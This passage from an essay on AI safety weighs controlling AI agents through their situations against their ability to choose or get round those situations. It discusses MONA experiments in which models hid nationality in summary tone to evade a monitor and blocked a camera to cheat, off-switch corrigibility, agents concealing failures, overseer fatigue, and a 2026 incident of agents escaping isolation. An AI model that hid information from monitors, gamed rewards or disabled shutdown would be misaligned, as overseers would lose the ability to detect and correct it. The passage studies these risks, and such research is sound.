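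In the second environment, the model summarised loan applications for itself without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only its summary. In the invented data, the right answer always matched the applicant's nationality and matched their cash flow 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model beat that by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's debts as very low relative to her income, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little to spare. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicants' nationality did not affect its performance.

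A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and neither model set it off. Farquhar and colleagues think the ordinary model probably tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began, rather than learning to hide it because of the monitor. When they once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still hid the information in its tone.

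The third environment most closely resembles tampering with an overseer. An agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one box into a hole, where a camera detects it and ends the game. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results from the original team's released data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed both boxes in during 91.5% of games, and did the task properly in 7.7%. The MONA agent did the task properly in 99.9% of games and never cheated.

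These results depend heavily on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on a result instead of the overseer's forecast. A second model with fixed weights read the summary and made the decision, and its score became the approval. The first model soon learned to signal nationality to the second through the tone of the summary. An overseer who waits to see what works before approving restores the incentive that MONA removes.

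Real overseers are also less reliable than the one in the camera game, whose approval came from a precomputed ideal strategy. Heath replaced that overseer with simple learned models. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. That isn't much evidence of safety, because an agent that can't do the task probably can't cheat at it either. The runs were also short, at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and Heath didn't repeat most of them.

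MONA limits agents to plans whose value an overseer can foresee. A MONA agent would struggle to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled experts and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering a user or misleading the overseer who gives the approval. Developers therefore have to design the agent's situation so that each step is too small for it to do anything unacceptable. The prisoner's dilemma results are a further reason for caution, because some of those learners were designed to be myopic and still learned to invest in their future.

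### Wanting the off-switch

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* goes further than removing particular incentives. It asks designers to ensure that an AI and its operators never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, designers should work out how to make the AI want the switch to exist before working out how to guard it.

The off-switch shows how much is involved in shaping what an AI wants. The AI has to want the switch to exist and want to stop when somebody presses it. It has to want the switch to reflect what the operators decide, without wanting to influence their decision in either direction. And it has to want the press to lead to an orderly shutdown and nothing else.

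Simple attempts to make an AI accept being switched off tend to create new problems. If designers only make an AI value having an off switch, an AI sent to fetch coffee will still want nobody to press it, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. If they make it want the switch pressed whenever the operators want that, it has a reason to change what the operators want. If they make it want to stop once the switch is pressed, it may first build a second agent to get the coffee. Arbital describes the whole issue as a major open problem.

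The path criterion would detect the second of those failures, because a path runs from the AI's action through the operators' wishes to its utility. Designers could try treating those wishes as delicate, so that the AI gains nothing by changing them. But an AI that is indifferent to its off-switch may still break it by accident. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the program that lets people stop it, because the program is large and rarely runs.

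A well-disposed agent would keep the switch working, and might ask for more checks than its designers planned. The classic example of self-binding is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He changes his own situation, as critics of designed situations expect a capable agent to do, but he does so to make himself safer.

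An AI agent might do something similar. Suppose a coding agent can see from its records that it cuts corners late in long jobs. Before starting one, it could ask for a second reviewer on any change to the tests and arrange for its log to go to a server it can't edit. A more capable agent would probably foresee more of its own weaknesses and design better checks. If so, greater control over its situation would make it safer. The agent would be following Doris's advice about the dinner invitation, and Kleingeld's reply also applies, because the agent needs a fairly dependable disposition to ask for checks.

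Overseers couldn't take such requests as proof of good character. An agent with bad aims might volunteer for checks that it knows how to evade, so someone else should choose the checks. It also matters whom the binding restrains. When Ulysses told his crew to ignore his later orders, he restrained only himself, but an agent that made its present instructions impossible to change would also restrain its overseers.

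### Wrong diagrams, side effects and old habits

The absence of a path is reassuring only if the diagram includes every path that matters. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that designers must know the causal structure, and that diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is and are poorly suited to causal relationships that change. The redesigned recommender could fail in this way. Suppose its developers retrain the model of users' tastes every week on recent clicks. This week's posts then change opinions, the opinions change clicks, and the clicks change next week's model, so the path the developers removed exists again, with more steps. Capable agents make this problem worse because they may find paths that no designer knew about, and can add nodes to their own diagrams by hiring a contractor or starting a copy of themselves.

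Even a correct diagram doesn't rule out harmful influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) proposed the redesigned recommender, and Armstrong and Gorman responded with a counterexample in which a video game's matching algorithm picks opponents so that new players will spend more. A player knows that a sword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good. After losing to an expert with a mace, the player overrates maces and buys one. Under the redesign, the algorithm has to predict what the player would have spent if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed.

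But watching the expert also teaches the player how to use a mace. The opinion and the skill always change together, so the algorithm has no data on players who gained the skill but kept the old opinion. Players might buy maces because they overrate them or because they can now use them, and the data fit both explanations equally well. If the algorithm learns the second explanation, it will predict that a player with the skill would buy a mace even with the old opinion, and it will keep matching new players with mace experts. More varied data would help, but players who have the skill without the new opinion may be rare and unusual, and one might buy the mace just for its looks.

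In the comments, the incentive researchers agreed that an agent with no control incentive over something may still influence it as a side effect. They had begun to say "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The reply was that the danger goes beyond side effects, since the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. That seems right for this example. The algorithm's objective contains no reward for misleading the player, but this does not make the player any better off.

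A further objection is that the path criterion describes strategies that are optimal for a given objective, and a trained system may be pursuing something else. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws a related distinction between an agent's intentions (why it chose its strategy) and control incentives (whether an optimal strategy would benefit from control). Removing an incentive from the objective doesn't guarantee that the agent has no such intention. Farquhar and colleagues note that their own method, MONA, stops training from rewarding multi-step tricks, but that a model may try them anyway if developers have given it a character of some kind.

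They also have some evidence that training can remove a bad habit. In one test of the camera game, an agent that always blocked the camera learned the intended behaviour through MONA training. But that agent had a single habit on a board of sixteen squares, and the training gave it constant practice in the situation where the habit appeared. A language model brings tendencies from human writing and many earlier rounds of training, and some may concern situations its developers never thought to include in the training.

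## What people do when they can leave or get round a situation

Most of the experiments behind situationism gave people little say over their situation. Walter Mischel, the psychologist whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* did much to start the debate, wrote in 1977 that some of the most striking differences between people may lie in how they select and construct their conditions, rather than in how they respond to the same conditions.

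Mischel's remark supports the critics of situationist safety only if people use this freedom often and if using it removes much of the effect the situation would otherwise have had. Psychologists, economists and criminologists have each measured parts of this. Their results depend heavily on who is choosing and what they have to give up to leave.

### Choosing where to spend time

Emmons, Diener and Larsen (1985) quote Mischel's remark in *Choice of Situations and Congruence Models of Interactionism* and test it on 109 students at the University of Illinois. The students filled in several personality questionnaires and reported how often they had done each of 36 leisure activities, such as skiing or phoning friends, in the past month. They also recorded how many social and sports events they attended over two weeks. Of 200 correlations between a trait and a choice of situation, 74 were statistically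 significant, compared with about ten expected by chance. For example, sociable students went to more social events, and extraverts tended to study in the library rather than at home.

The correlation between sociability and attendance at social events was 0.48. This was one of the larger correlations, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in attendance (0.48² = 0.23). Emmons and colleagues accept that personality is only one influence on where people go, but they argue that traits "operate twice", affecting whether someone enters a situation and then how they behave in it. An experiment that assigns people to situations can detect only the effect on behaviour, so it underestimates how much personality matters.

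Doris attributed much of people's apparent consistency to how similar their weeks are. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the weeks may be similar because people keep choosing the same things. For example, someone who never drinks too much may avoid bars, so we couldn't tell from a record of her drinking whether she would drink moderately in one.

The same three psychologists had found weaker evidence a year earlier, using a better method. For *Person x situation interactions*, Diener, Larsen and Emmons (1984) collected reports of 42 people's activities and moods on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. People with a strong need for order spent more time in familiar kinds of situation, and extraverts spent more time in sociable recreation. But several other expected links didn't appear, and people with a strong need for company spent less time in social situations than others did. People also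 didn't spend more time in settings where they felt better. The psychologists concluded that such effects exist but are "not necessarily strong or easily predictable".

In the 1985 paper, Emmons and colleagues suggest that categories like "social" were too broad. An extravert may want a party, while someone with a strong need for company may prefer a quiet evening with two close friends. This explanation is plausible, though they thought of it after seeing the results. It also points to a practical difficulty in predicting what an agent will select, because the observer may not have thought to record the feature that attracts the agent.

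Evidence from ordinary leisure therefore gives the critics only modest support. People do tend to choose situations that suit them, but the tendency is weak. It may be stronger when they want something badly, since little depends on their leisure choices.

### Who volunteers for a prison

The best-known dispute over selection concerns the Stanford prison experiment. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues advertised for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". Of the 75 who responded, they picked the 24 who seemed most stable and mature, and assigned them at random to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They planned to run the experiment for up to two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were treating prisoners sadistically. Zimbardo presented the result as evidence that a powerful situation can lead good people to do evil.

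Random assignment makes it unlikely that the guards started out crueller than the prisoners, but it can't show whether the 24 as a group differed from the students who read the advertisement and didn't apply. In *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, an early version of a paper they published in 2007, Carnahan and McFarland tested this by placing two advertisements in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee. One copied the wording from 1971 and offered $70 a day, the original $15 adjusted for inflation. The other was the same except that it left out "of prison life". They screened out 48 applicants with a personal or family history of mental illness or crime, or repeated antisocial behaviour.

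When the advertisement left out the words "of prison life", 61 suitable students applied within two weeks. The prison study took about six weeks, with advertisements in two extra newspapers, to attract 30. Those 30 scored higher on average than the 61 for aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, readiness to manipulate others and support for social hierarchy, and lower for empathy and altruism.

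The differences were modest. The largest, for aggression, was 0.68 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A statistical model using all seven traits correctly classified which study someone had applied for in 73 of 91 cases, or 80%. Guessing "psychological study" every time would have been right in 67%. The model correctly classified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers, and Carnahan and McFarland think that many of the others mainly wanted the money.

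They also checked whether applicants had merely described themselves as the kind of person a prison study would want. They asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if they were applying, and those who imagined applying to the prison study scored no differently from those who imagined applying to the general one. This makes it more likely that the two groups of real applicants differed in personality.

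Carnahan and McFarland did not run a simulated prison, so they measured selection but not its effect on conduct. They acknowledge that their control group might have behaved just as cruelly. They explain that small differences could matter because groups tend to intensify whatever their members already lean towards. The Psychologist quotes their suggestion that similar people may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". In the published paper, *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), they conclude that their findings favour an explanation that combines person and situation over a strictly situationist one.

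Craig Haney, who had helped run the original experiment, replied with Zimbardo in 2009. They complained of "persistent dispositionalism", meaning that psychologists keep attributing harmful conduct to individual traits when the context drives it, whatever the evidence. The original experiment offers some support for this, since personality tests mostly failed to predict how people behaved within either role. But this is weaker evidence against selection than it appears, because if the advertisement had attracted people who were already rather alike, the tests would have found few differences from which to predict behaviour.

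Scores from 1971 don't settle the matter either. Carnahan and McFarland calculate that the participants averaged about 4.57 on a scale of authoritarianism. The 2,099 people tested when psychologists developed the scale averaged 3.78, and a sample of inmates at San Quentin averaged 4.73. But the developers published those two averages in 1950, and attitudes may have changed by 1971. The mock prisoners also scored higher than the guards (4.78 against 4.36), so authoritarianism can't explain why the guards were the abusive ones, and their role explains it much better.

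*A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (McFarland and Carnahan, 2009), a reply to Haney and Zimbardo, adds that other people also select who enters a situation. McFarland and Carnahan had already discussed Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees. The guards' company commander testified that two leading abusers had asked to work in the block where the abuse happened, and that he agreed because they had worked in prisons before and he had not. Someone who wants to be in a certain situation can often get there by looking well qualified for it.

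Each side holds a more moderate view than the one its opponents attack. In APS Observer's *Not So Situational*, a group of critics cited a summary of over 25,000 studies, which found that personality and situations contribute almost equally to various outcomes. But Zimbardo had claimed only that situations win "in given contexts", as a reviewer conceded in a note beneath Zimbardo's letter in *Letter/Observer Forum*. In *Statement from Philip Zimbardo*, he calls the experiment a cautionary tale about what might happen to people, and denies that guards always or even usually behave as his did.

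Self-selection doesn't distort every study. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences?* reports that students who gave more in an unrelated charity appeal were no more likely than others to take part in laboratory experiments. An invitation to an unspecified experiment tells generous people little about whether it would suit them, while one that mentions "prison life" tells aggressive people much more. People can choose a situation only on the basis of what they can foresee about it, and this would limit an AI agent too.

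### Leaving before anyone asks

Experiments on giving can measure how much people's conduct changes when they have a way out, which Carnahan and McFarland could not do. Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one participant divides a sum of money and another has to accept the division. Many people share. In 2012 the economists Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber reported that sharing fell when participants could skip the game and keep a fixed sum instead, because some of those who would have shared preferred to avoid the choice. Paying people extra to play brought more of them back into the game, but mostly those who shared little.

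DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested the same idea in door-to-door fundraising. Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers approached 7,668 households in towns around Chicago on behalf of either a well-regarded local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. Some households got no warning, some got a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and others got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

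A flyer should bring more people to the door if they give because they enjoy it, and fewer if they give because they hate saying no. When households got no flyer, 41% opened the door. The plain flyer reduced that by 9%, to about 37%, and the flyer with a box reduced it by 23%, to about 32%. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the flyer with a box reduced the share of households that gave to the hospital by 28%, from a baseline of 7%, and the share that gave to the other charity by about 40%, from 5%.

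The drop was almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less, and larger gifts rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Social pressure fits these results better than a wish to avoid spending time with a fundraiser. People who wanted to give without meeting one could have sent a cheque or donated online, but only one of the 7,668 households did.

DellaVigna and colleagues model the pressure as a cost that falls on anyone who gives less than some expected amount while the fundraiser is standing there:

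cost of giving g = S × (expected amount − g), if g is below the expected amount.

Here S is the strength of the pressure. The cost is zero for anyone who gives at least the expected amount or isn't at home. They estimate that refusing the hospital outright felt as bad as losing about $3.80, and refusing the other charity felt as bad as losing about $1.40. They also estimate that half of the donors would have preferred not to meet the fundraiser.

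On this model, a situation stops influencing someone when escaping it is less trouble than facing it. A person who cares nothing for the hospital would accept up to about $3.80 worth of inconvenience to avoid having to refuse. Being out for an hour may be more trouble than that, but ticking a box is hardly any. This helps explain why only the flyer with the box reduced giving. DellaVigna and colleagues also think the plain flyer led some willing givers to make sure they were home, which offset the loss of reluctant ones.

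The pressure at the door seems to have changed little. Among households that opened, about 17% gave to the hospital when there was no warning (7 ÷ 41) and about 16% with the box. For the other charity, the rate fell from about 12% to just under 10%. These figures are rough, because the 41% rate of opening covers both charities, but they suggest that most of the decline in giving came from households not opening the door. Someone who looked only at the households that opened would have thought the fundraisers were nearly as persuasive as before.

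Making a request more forceful can lead more people to avoid it. James Andreoni and colleagues placed Salvation Army fundraisers at the entrances of a supermarket and found that shoppers gave more when the fundraisers spoke to them, but that more shoppers also avoided those entrances. An AI agent could likewise avoid review more often if overseers made it slower and stricter but let the agent choose when to request it.

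Even when they could easily avoid the request, though, the households gave 72% as often to the hospital as before, and 60% as often to the other charity. Some of those donors wanted to give, so their gifts don't show that they still felt pressured. Some presumably hadn't read the flyer. The requests were also small and uninvited, and DellaVigna and colleagues warn that people may have different motives for the rest of their giving.

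### Blocking one route to a crime

A household can avoid a situation entirely by ticking a box, but an offender who finds a new lock on a door still wants what is behind it and may try the next house. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American resource for police, lists five forms of this displacement, in which offenders may change the place, time, target or method, or commit another type of crime.

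Measures such as locks and lighting can prevent crime without displacing it to other situations. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that changed situations to prevent crime. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of change, which gave 574 observations in all. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations. Diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where nobody has taken any measures, appeared in 27%. In 13 studies that allowed a comparison of sizes, any displacement to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so crime still tended to fall overall.

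*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a later review of 43 quasi-experimental studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. For most crime, blocking one route does not simply lead people to take another.

The details are less reassuring. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the observations by type:

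| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common only when observations about place are included. Among the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 84 (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). This matters for AI agents because one that gets round a control is more likely to change its method or target than to move to another neighbourhood. Changes of method were also among the least studied, with 49 of the 572 observations.

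These percentages are only a rough guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to support a confident answer. Researchers also miss some displacement, because offenders may move to a district whose records the researchers don't have, or take up crimes that victims seldom report, such as internet fraud. We expect the cleverest forms of displacement to be missing from the data most often.

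### Metal detectors

Terrorist groups adapted much more than most criminals do. In January 1973 airports in the United States and elsewhere began screening passengers with metal detectors. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, estimated the effect using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, allowing for the way different kinds of attack rise and fall together. They found that the detectors reduced aircraft hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking.

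In the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources. When one kind of attack starts to require more resources, a group puts its effort into similar kinds, which is a human example of the behaviour described in the nearest unblocked strategy argument. Hijackings and kidnappings are close substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity.

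CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security reduced hijackings by about six per unit of time and increased other attacks by about 6.8. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on the two combined. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they probably cover many of the same events. The United States and Cuba also signed an agreement against hijacking in February 1973, which makes it harder to say how much of the fall in hijackings was due to tighter security.

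Displacement can still leave people better off if the new attacks do less harm, but in this case they may have done more. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s. Attackers also changed targets when the United States fortified its embassies, attacking embassy grounds less often and diplomats outside them more often.

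Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe hijackers who got past the detectors with plastic guns, or with bottles of supposedly flammable liquid that they threatened to ignite. Many of those who used the bottles, around 1980, wanted to reach Cuba and claim asylum. A kidnapping would not have taken them there, so they had more reason to get past the detector than to switch to another crime. How an agent responds to a barrier depends on which other routes lead to what it wants, and a designer who doesn't know the agent's aim can only guess what it will try next.

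Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that governments have to keep updating their barriers to stay ahead. Even so, the detectors made air travel safer. Hijackings fell sharply and stayed lower for several years. The detectors were much less successful against terrorism in general, a broader aim than the one they were built for.

### Casual and determined offenders

A lock usually prevents burglary, while a metal detector merely redirects terrorism. Much of the explanation is that most offenders aren't very committed. In its overview *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) expects many offenders to give up when they lose an easy target, instead of finding another. For example, a traveller who steals hangers from hotel wardrobes is unlikely to go looking for hotels that don't secure theirs. After police and councils closed streets to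 disrupt a prostitution market in London, researchers found that many of the women gave up prostitution altogether, because they had been doing it for easy money.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects highly motivated offenders to adapt, with people who steal to pay for drugs turning to other crimes that pay for them, and career criminals making the effort to learn new methods. It adds that offenders move most readily to places, targets and methods they already know, and that they need suitable opportunities nearby. Even highly motivated offenders lose time while they look for a new area or learn a new skill, so crime falls at least for a while.

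In a mixed population, a measure's overall success rate can overstate how well it works against the people who matter most. Suppose that 90 of 100 would-be thieves are casual and 10 are determined. A new lock stops all of the casual thieves and two of the determined ones, so it prevents 92% of the thefts. That figure is accurate, but it mostly reflects the lock's effect on casual thieves. The owner then adds a second lock of the same quality. Only determined thieves are left, and if the second lock stops them at the same rate as the first, it will prevent just 20% of the remaining thefts.

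The households near Chicago also fit this pattern. People who cared little either way changed their behaviour as soon as they could opt out by ticking a box, while those who gave more than $10 carried on giving. In both cases, a change in the situation had the most effect on people without a strong aim of their own.

### How far people are a guide to AI agents

The human evidence supports a limited version of the objection. Situational measures often lose part of their effect when people can leave or adapt, but they usually keep most of it when the opposition is casual. A determined opponent with a good substitute may cancel nearly all of it. How much of the effect remains depends on how badly someone wants what the measure denies them, how hard the measure is to get round, and whether anything else would serve as well.

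People who are blocked from using one method often fail to switch to another because they lack knowledge or time, or are attached to what they know. All of these may differ in AI agents. A burglar who has only forced back doors can't easily become a forger, but a language model may already know something about both trades, and trying another method may take it a few seconds. Hijackings picked up again from 1978, about five years after airport metal detectors were introduced. Designers will probably have less time than that to respond to a capable agent, particularly if many copies can share whatever one of them discovers.

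Average results from crime prevention are also less reassuring when the agents are copies of one model. Crime prevention works well partly because most offenders in a city are casual, so a measure that fails against one in ten of them is still a good one. But a thousand copies of one model, given the same kind of task, will tend to be alike. If that model is strongly committed to something a control prevents, nearly all of the copies may be determined to get round it. A developer can't estimate how likely that is from a review of a hundred burglary projects.

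Other differences favour the designers. A developer can restrict an agent to approved tools, whereas police can't remove every unlocked door from a city and fundraisers can't forbid people to go out. An agent may not have the lasting motives that keep a drug user or a terrorist group going after each setback. If its aim comes from the task, that aim may disappear when the task ends or somebody rewrites the instructions.

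Researchers can also run experiments on AI agents that they could never run on burglars. They can give the same agent the same task many times, vary how much it loses by getting round a control, from nothing to a lot, and see how large a loss it will accept. Carnahan and McFarland would have had to build a prison to see how their volunteers behaved in one, but a developer can record which situations an AI agent chooses and then put another copy of the agent in the situations it avoided.

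## What AI agents now do to their surroundings and overseers

Researchers have begun to record which situations AI models choose, and incidents in 2026 have shown what some agents do when their situation obstructs them. Agents clearly affect their situations already, but their reasons are much less clear. An agent that removes its monitoring may want to be free of it, may be trying to finish a job that the monitoring blocks, or may have misread an instruction.

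If an agent's choices come from a stable aim, they should be similar across tasks and wordings and depend on real consequences rather than appearances. Few of the studies and incidents so far provide evidence of both.

### Leaving a conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave language models three ways to end a conversation: a tool, a phrase with the same effect, and an inserted question asking whether the model wanted to leave. They took real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots and had three open models reply to each of the user's messages. Depending on the model and the method, the models chose to leave between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations.

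Those figures are probably too high. About 22% of exits under the question method were false alarms, and the earlier replies in these conversations came from a different model, which made models leave up to four times as often. After correcting for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations.

Researchers examined 8,319 conversations that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had left, to find out when models leave. Many involved abuse, sexual requests or harmful requests. The model also left when users asked it to switch between roles, and sometimes when they correctly pointed out that it had made a mistake. The sample is odd in places, since over 700 of the conversations were about fish dying from farts and probably came from a single user.

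The researchers then built test prompts covering 163 kinds of situation that might lead a model to leave. Even on these, the median rate of leaving was only 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Rates varied substantially with the type of exit and the wording of the prompt.

One result looks a little like displacement. Jailbreaks are prompts that get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When Ensign and colleagues used them on two small Qwen models, the models refused less but often left more. With a jailbreak, a model left without refusing in up to 34% of cases, compared with at most 2% without one. Perhaps the models still had some tendency to avoid the requests and left instead of refusing. But jailbreaks are themselves strange and manipulative, and the models may have left because of that.

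Whether models left depended heavily on how the exit was described. A model with a settled wish to avoid certain requests should leave regardless of the description, so these results look more like a response to circumstances than like models steering their own situations. Using an exit that developers provide also doesn't bypass their controls. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations as a last resort, and a model that uses it gives up any further influence over that user.

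### Choosing between tasks

Models make steadier choices between tasks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model start work on the one it picked. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. They picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even when the two kinds of job required the same amount of text. This difference was larger in more capable models.

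In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They nearly always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of abstract reflection they produce when they can write whatever they like. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and on the researchers' scale, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

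That aversion to bad news is the finding most relevant to oversight. An agent that writes its own progress report chooses what to include, so it can leave out a failed test without saying anything false. The aversion appeared in all 20 of Wang and colleagues' models, but the models were choosing between questions from strangers, so we don't know whether they would also avoid bad news in a report to an overseer.

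The researchers measured consistency by counting cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the inconsistency came from models that tended to pick the option in a particular position. Without the six most affected models, the correlation was still −0.60. On a set of professional tasks, without the seven most affected models, it was only −0.25, which is not statistically significant for 13 models.

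These are dispositions in the ordinary sense, and they seem firmer in more capable models, at least on these questions. This supports the critics' assumption that capable agents can choose among situations fairly consistently. It doesn't show that the agents want to avoid supervision, because none of the options involved less supervision.

We also don't know how much a model would give up to get the task it prefers. The fundraising study near Chicago could measure how much households wanted to avoid a request because avoiding it took some effort. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models could choose a task without giving anything up. Wang and colleagues cite Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. If a preference can't get a model to work harder, it may not be strong enough to make the model get round a control,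 although nobody has tested that directly.

A model's preferences may also depend on the role it is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a simple program to predict two open models' task choices from their internal activity. While a model was reading about a task, they strengthened the pattern the program had found. This strongly influenced which task the model completed, so the pattern seems to help cause the choice. When they instructed a model to adopt an evil persona, its preferences shifted, and the pattern shifted with them. The preferences an overseer measures in one role may therefore not hold in another.

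### Agents with nothing to do

An agent with a strong aim of its own might pursue it when nobody has given it a task. Wang and colleagues told models that they had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 336 of 400 essays contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common subjects. The models differed more when they had web access and a computer. Some drew mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models did more in each session.

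In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle's output became the input to the next. He sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project, such as inventing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. Three of the models followed the same pattern in all three runs. If the patterns had occurred at random in those proportions, three or more models would have done so about 3% of the time.

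So at least some models use their freedom in characteristic ways. But Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run, even though Szeider had set its randomness to zero. The instructions also described the agent as "task-free" and "designed for continuous exploration", which may have encouraged introspection.

Neither study reports an agent using its free time to seek resources or escape control. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little opportunity to do either. Szeider's agents could only store notes and send messages to an operator, and Wang and colleagues stopped each session after ten turns. The agents in both studies also had no task to finish, unlike those involved in the worst incidents of 2026.

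### Wearing down the overseer

An agent can weaken human oversight of it without choosing to. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents gradually damages the abilities that overseers need. Someone who uses a coding agent usually has to supervise it too, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After approving many requests, people stop reading them closely (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong (automation bias), and they agree with a system more readily if they see its answer before forming their own view.

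Loss of skill is slower. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to be worse for beginners, who may never learn the work well enough to judge it. A study they cite by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers also took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

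The evidence that these effects exist is better than the evidence on their size. Much of it comes from older kinds of automation or from self-reports. One study recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. They don't estimate how many more errors a tired overseer misses.

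An employer might not notice when a reviewer becomes much worse at catching bad requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests a month, of which ten deserve refusal. A fresh reviewer refuses nine of those ten, but six months later she refuses only five. Five bad requests now get through instead of one, yet her overall approval rate has risen only from 99.1% to 99.5%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, which would reveal the decline directly. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than the job.

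Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more output like that, making careful review even less likely. This can happen without the agent intending it. It would become manipulation only if the agent predicted what its overseer was unlikely to inspect and hid a problem there. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, citing evidence that agents sometimes conceal failure by fabricating files or substituting other sources for ones they couldn't reach.

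This is evocation, and most of it comes from poor design. It can do damage similar to that of agents steering away from supervision, though it doesn't support the claim that they do. In the earlier arithmetic, designers supervised 99% of an agent's situations, and its misconduct rate was about 0.3%. If reviewers stopped reading in a tenth of those supervised situations, and the agent behaved there as it does without supervision, the rate would rise to about 2.3%. This assumes the agent would notice that nobody was reading. Otherwise, the appearance of supervision might keep it well behaved.

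One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and several of their remedies are ways for workplaces to adapt. For example, reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotate between jobs, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Such measures work best when they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

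### The July 2026 evaluation

The clearest case of agents changing their surroundings occurred at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents meant to work in isolation organised an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation it carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

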